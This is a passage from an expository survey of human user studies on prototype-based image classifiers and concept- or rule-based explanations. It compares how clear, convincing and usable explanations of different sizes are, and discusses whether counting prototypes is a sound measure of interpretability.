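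The size of the explanations also affected what the researchers could test. ProtoTree's full tree overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants in the main study made only the last two decisions on a path themselves. For ProtoPNet, the researchers left out most of the technical detail and focused on the matched regions. The low scores therefore come from displays that were simpler than the real explanations.

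### Clear prototypes, unconvincing matches

Davoodi and colleagues, in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that people mean different things by a rating such as "somewhat similar", so they asked participants to make choices instead. Their experiments, also on Mechanical Turk, covered birds, cars and a small set of wild and domestic cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

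Participants saw two prototypes at a time, usually from different models, and said whether one, both or neither highlighted a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In a separate experiment, they judged whether a prototype and the region it had matched in a new picture showed the same thing. In the last experiment, they saw the ten most active prototypes for a picture and guessed the model's prediction. These are the results:

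| Model | Prototype accepted as clear | Match accepted as similar | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

For every model, people accepted fewer than half of the matches, even when they found almost all of the model's prototypes clear. A person can recognise a bird's wing in a prototype and still not see why the model matched it to the region in the new picture.

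People guessed ProtoPNet's predictions correctly 96% of the time, although they accepted only 40% of its matches. They could have done this by comparing the scores of the class numbers and ignoring the pictures. The display gave each prototype a class number and a confidence score relative to the best match, and the instructions said that the prediction depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. The result suggests that people can follow how the model adds up the scores, which is useful, but they may not have understood the visual similarities behind them.

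ProtoPool had the smallest global size on birds, but its explanations were the hardest to follow. Its low score may partly result from sharing prototypes between classes, since participants saw up to three class numbers for each prototype and had to work out which one counted. The score also covers only pictures for which the ten displayed prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. On birds, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%.

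The table also gives rough evidence about diversity. TesNet and SPARROW both penalise prototypes that point in similar directions in the latent space, yet they came first and last for clarity. When participants chose between a ProtoPNet prototype and a SPARROW one, they picked ProtoPNet's 55% of the time. A diversity penalty therefore doesn't guarantee prototypes that people find clear, but it may still affect readers, since the models differ in other ways too. Participants weren't asked in any of the experiments whether the prototypes in a set looked different from one another.

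*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment* describes another user study of ProtoPNet-style models, based on the game "Guess who?", and similarly concludes that such prototypes are still far from definite explanations.

### Longer lists and longer rules

Better evidence on the number of items comes from explanations that don't use prototypes. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, studied explanations that list *concepts*, which are named features such as "bed" or "stove". Their 125 participants marked which concepts were present in photographs of scenes. A program used these answers to calculate scores for four kinds of scene, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring kind was the one the model had predicted.

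Three groups of participants worked with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group instead compared the photograph with example pictures, ten for each explanation.

| Explanation | Median seconds per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
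| 10 example pictures | 11.6 | – | 60.0% |

The longer lists took more time because participants had to judge every concept. But participants also spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8, and missed more of the concepts that were present. The extra concepts did not help them identify the prediction. Participants shown example pictures did almost as well in much less time. With about 31 people per group, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

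Most participants preferred an explanation longer than the shortest one offered. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed them how many of the model's predictions an explanation could account for with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and asked which they preferred. The most popular choice was 16, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4 concepts. The researchers recommend staying below 32 concepts, a much higher limit than the seven items that authors often take from Miller.

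This experiment varied the local size only for concepts. The group given examples always saw ten, so the results don't show whether three or thirty would have been better.

The closest evidence on length comes from a study of written rules. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises this 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues, which had 100 participants. Longer explanations, repeated variables and more *cognitive chunks* (newly defined concepts that people have to keep in mind) made participants slower and less satisfied. The summary mentions no effect on accuracy.

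Lage and colleagues studied the same question in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using sets of if-then rules. They asked participants to work out a system's answer from its rules, to check a suggested answer, and to say whether changing the input would affect whether the answer was correct. New concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did. This suggests that word count doesn't fully measure length, and that a prototype with one unfamiliar medical term might take more effort to understand than a longer one in everyday words.

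These results support short prototypes only indirectly. A reader has to work through a rule to apply it, and each added condition can change the answer. A reader comparing a case with a stored review or photograph can skim, skip what is irrelevant and stop once the resemblance is obvious. Extra length may therefore slow readers less with examples than with rules.

Recent research on explanations by examples also leaves the question open. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated *counterfactual explanations*, which show how a case would have to differ to get another result. Each explanation was a table comparing the original case with one altered version, so the number of examples never varied. The same design would suit prototypes well. Participants could rate sets that differ only in size or variety, and researchers could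 check whether the formulas for sparsity and diversity predict the ratings.

Few experiments appear to have varied only the number, length or diversity of the prototypes while keeping the model and the selection method fixed. None of the studies described here did so.

### Is it worth counting matches that people don't see?

If people reject most of a model's matches, counting prototypes arguably measures the wrong thing, because an explanation with three incomprehensible examples isn't better than one with ten good ones. The small rating study of ProtoAttend also suggested that readers benefit mostly from seeing an example of the predicted class and much less from the particular match.

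A short display can make the problem worse. Suppose that a reader accepts 40% of a model's matches, about the rate for ProtoPNet, and that the matches are independent. The chance that the reader sees no convincing match is 60% with one prototype, 22% with three and below 1% with ten. But the display of ten also contains six unconvincing matches on average, which the reader has to interpret.

Using fewer prototypes may also make each match less convincing. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each of seven kinds of animal. It was about 88% accurate, but the researchers thought the prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. This can happen because, to classify a picture correctly, the model only needs the right prototype to be closer than the wrong ones, even if it is still far away. The researchers didn't have participants rate this model.

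Counting prototypes is still useful because people have to look at a prototype before they can reject it. If an auditor needs ten seconds for each, checking ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes takes about five and a half hours, while checking 200 takes 33 minutes. These times are the same whether the auditor accepts 40% of the prototypes or 90%. People also had trouble with ProtoTree's full tree, which shows that a model can be too large for people to test its matches fairly.

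The defence is sound about effort. The number of prototypes limits how much a person has to inspect, but it doesn't measure what they gain. To account for both, we can combine the number with the share of matches that people accept. At the rates in the table above, a reader looks at about 2.5 of ProtoPNet's prototypes for every convincing match, and at about 3.2 of ProtoPool's. A designer can lower the effort by showing fewer prototypes or raise the benefit by making the matches more convincing. The objection applies only to designers who show fewer prototypes and assume that the matches are more convincing as well.

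The quality of the matches and the accuracy of the model can be improved separately, at least in principle. Ming and colleagues rewrote the prototypes that had lost the vote to improve the matches directly, and the model remained as accurate as before. They needed only about a dozen opinions per question to find the weak prototypes, so it would be practical to do the same for other models of everyday text or pictures.
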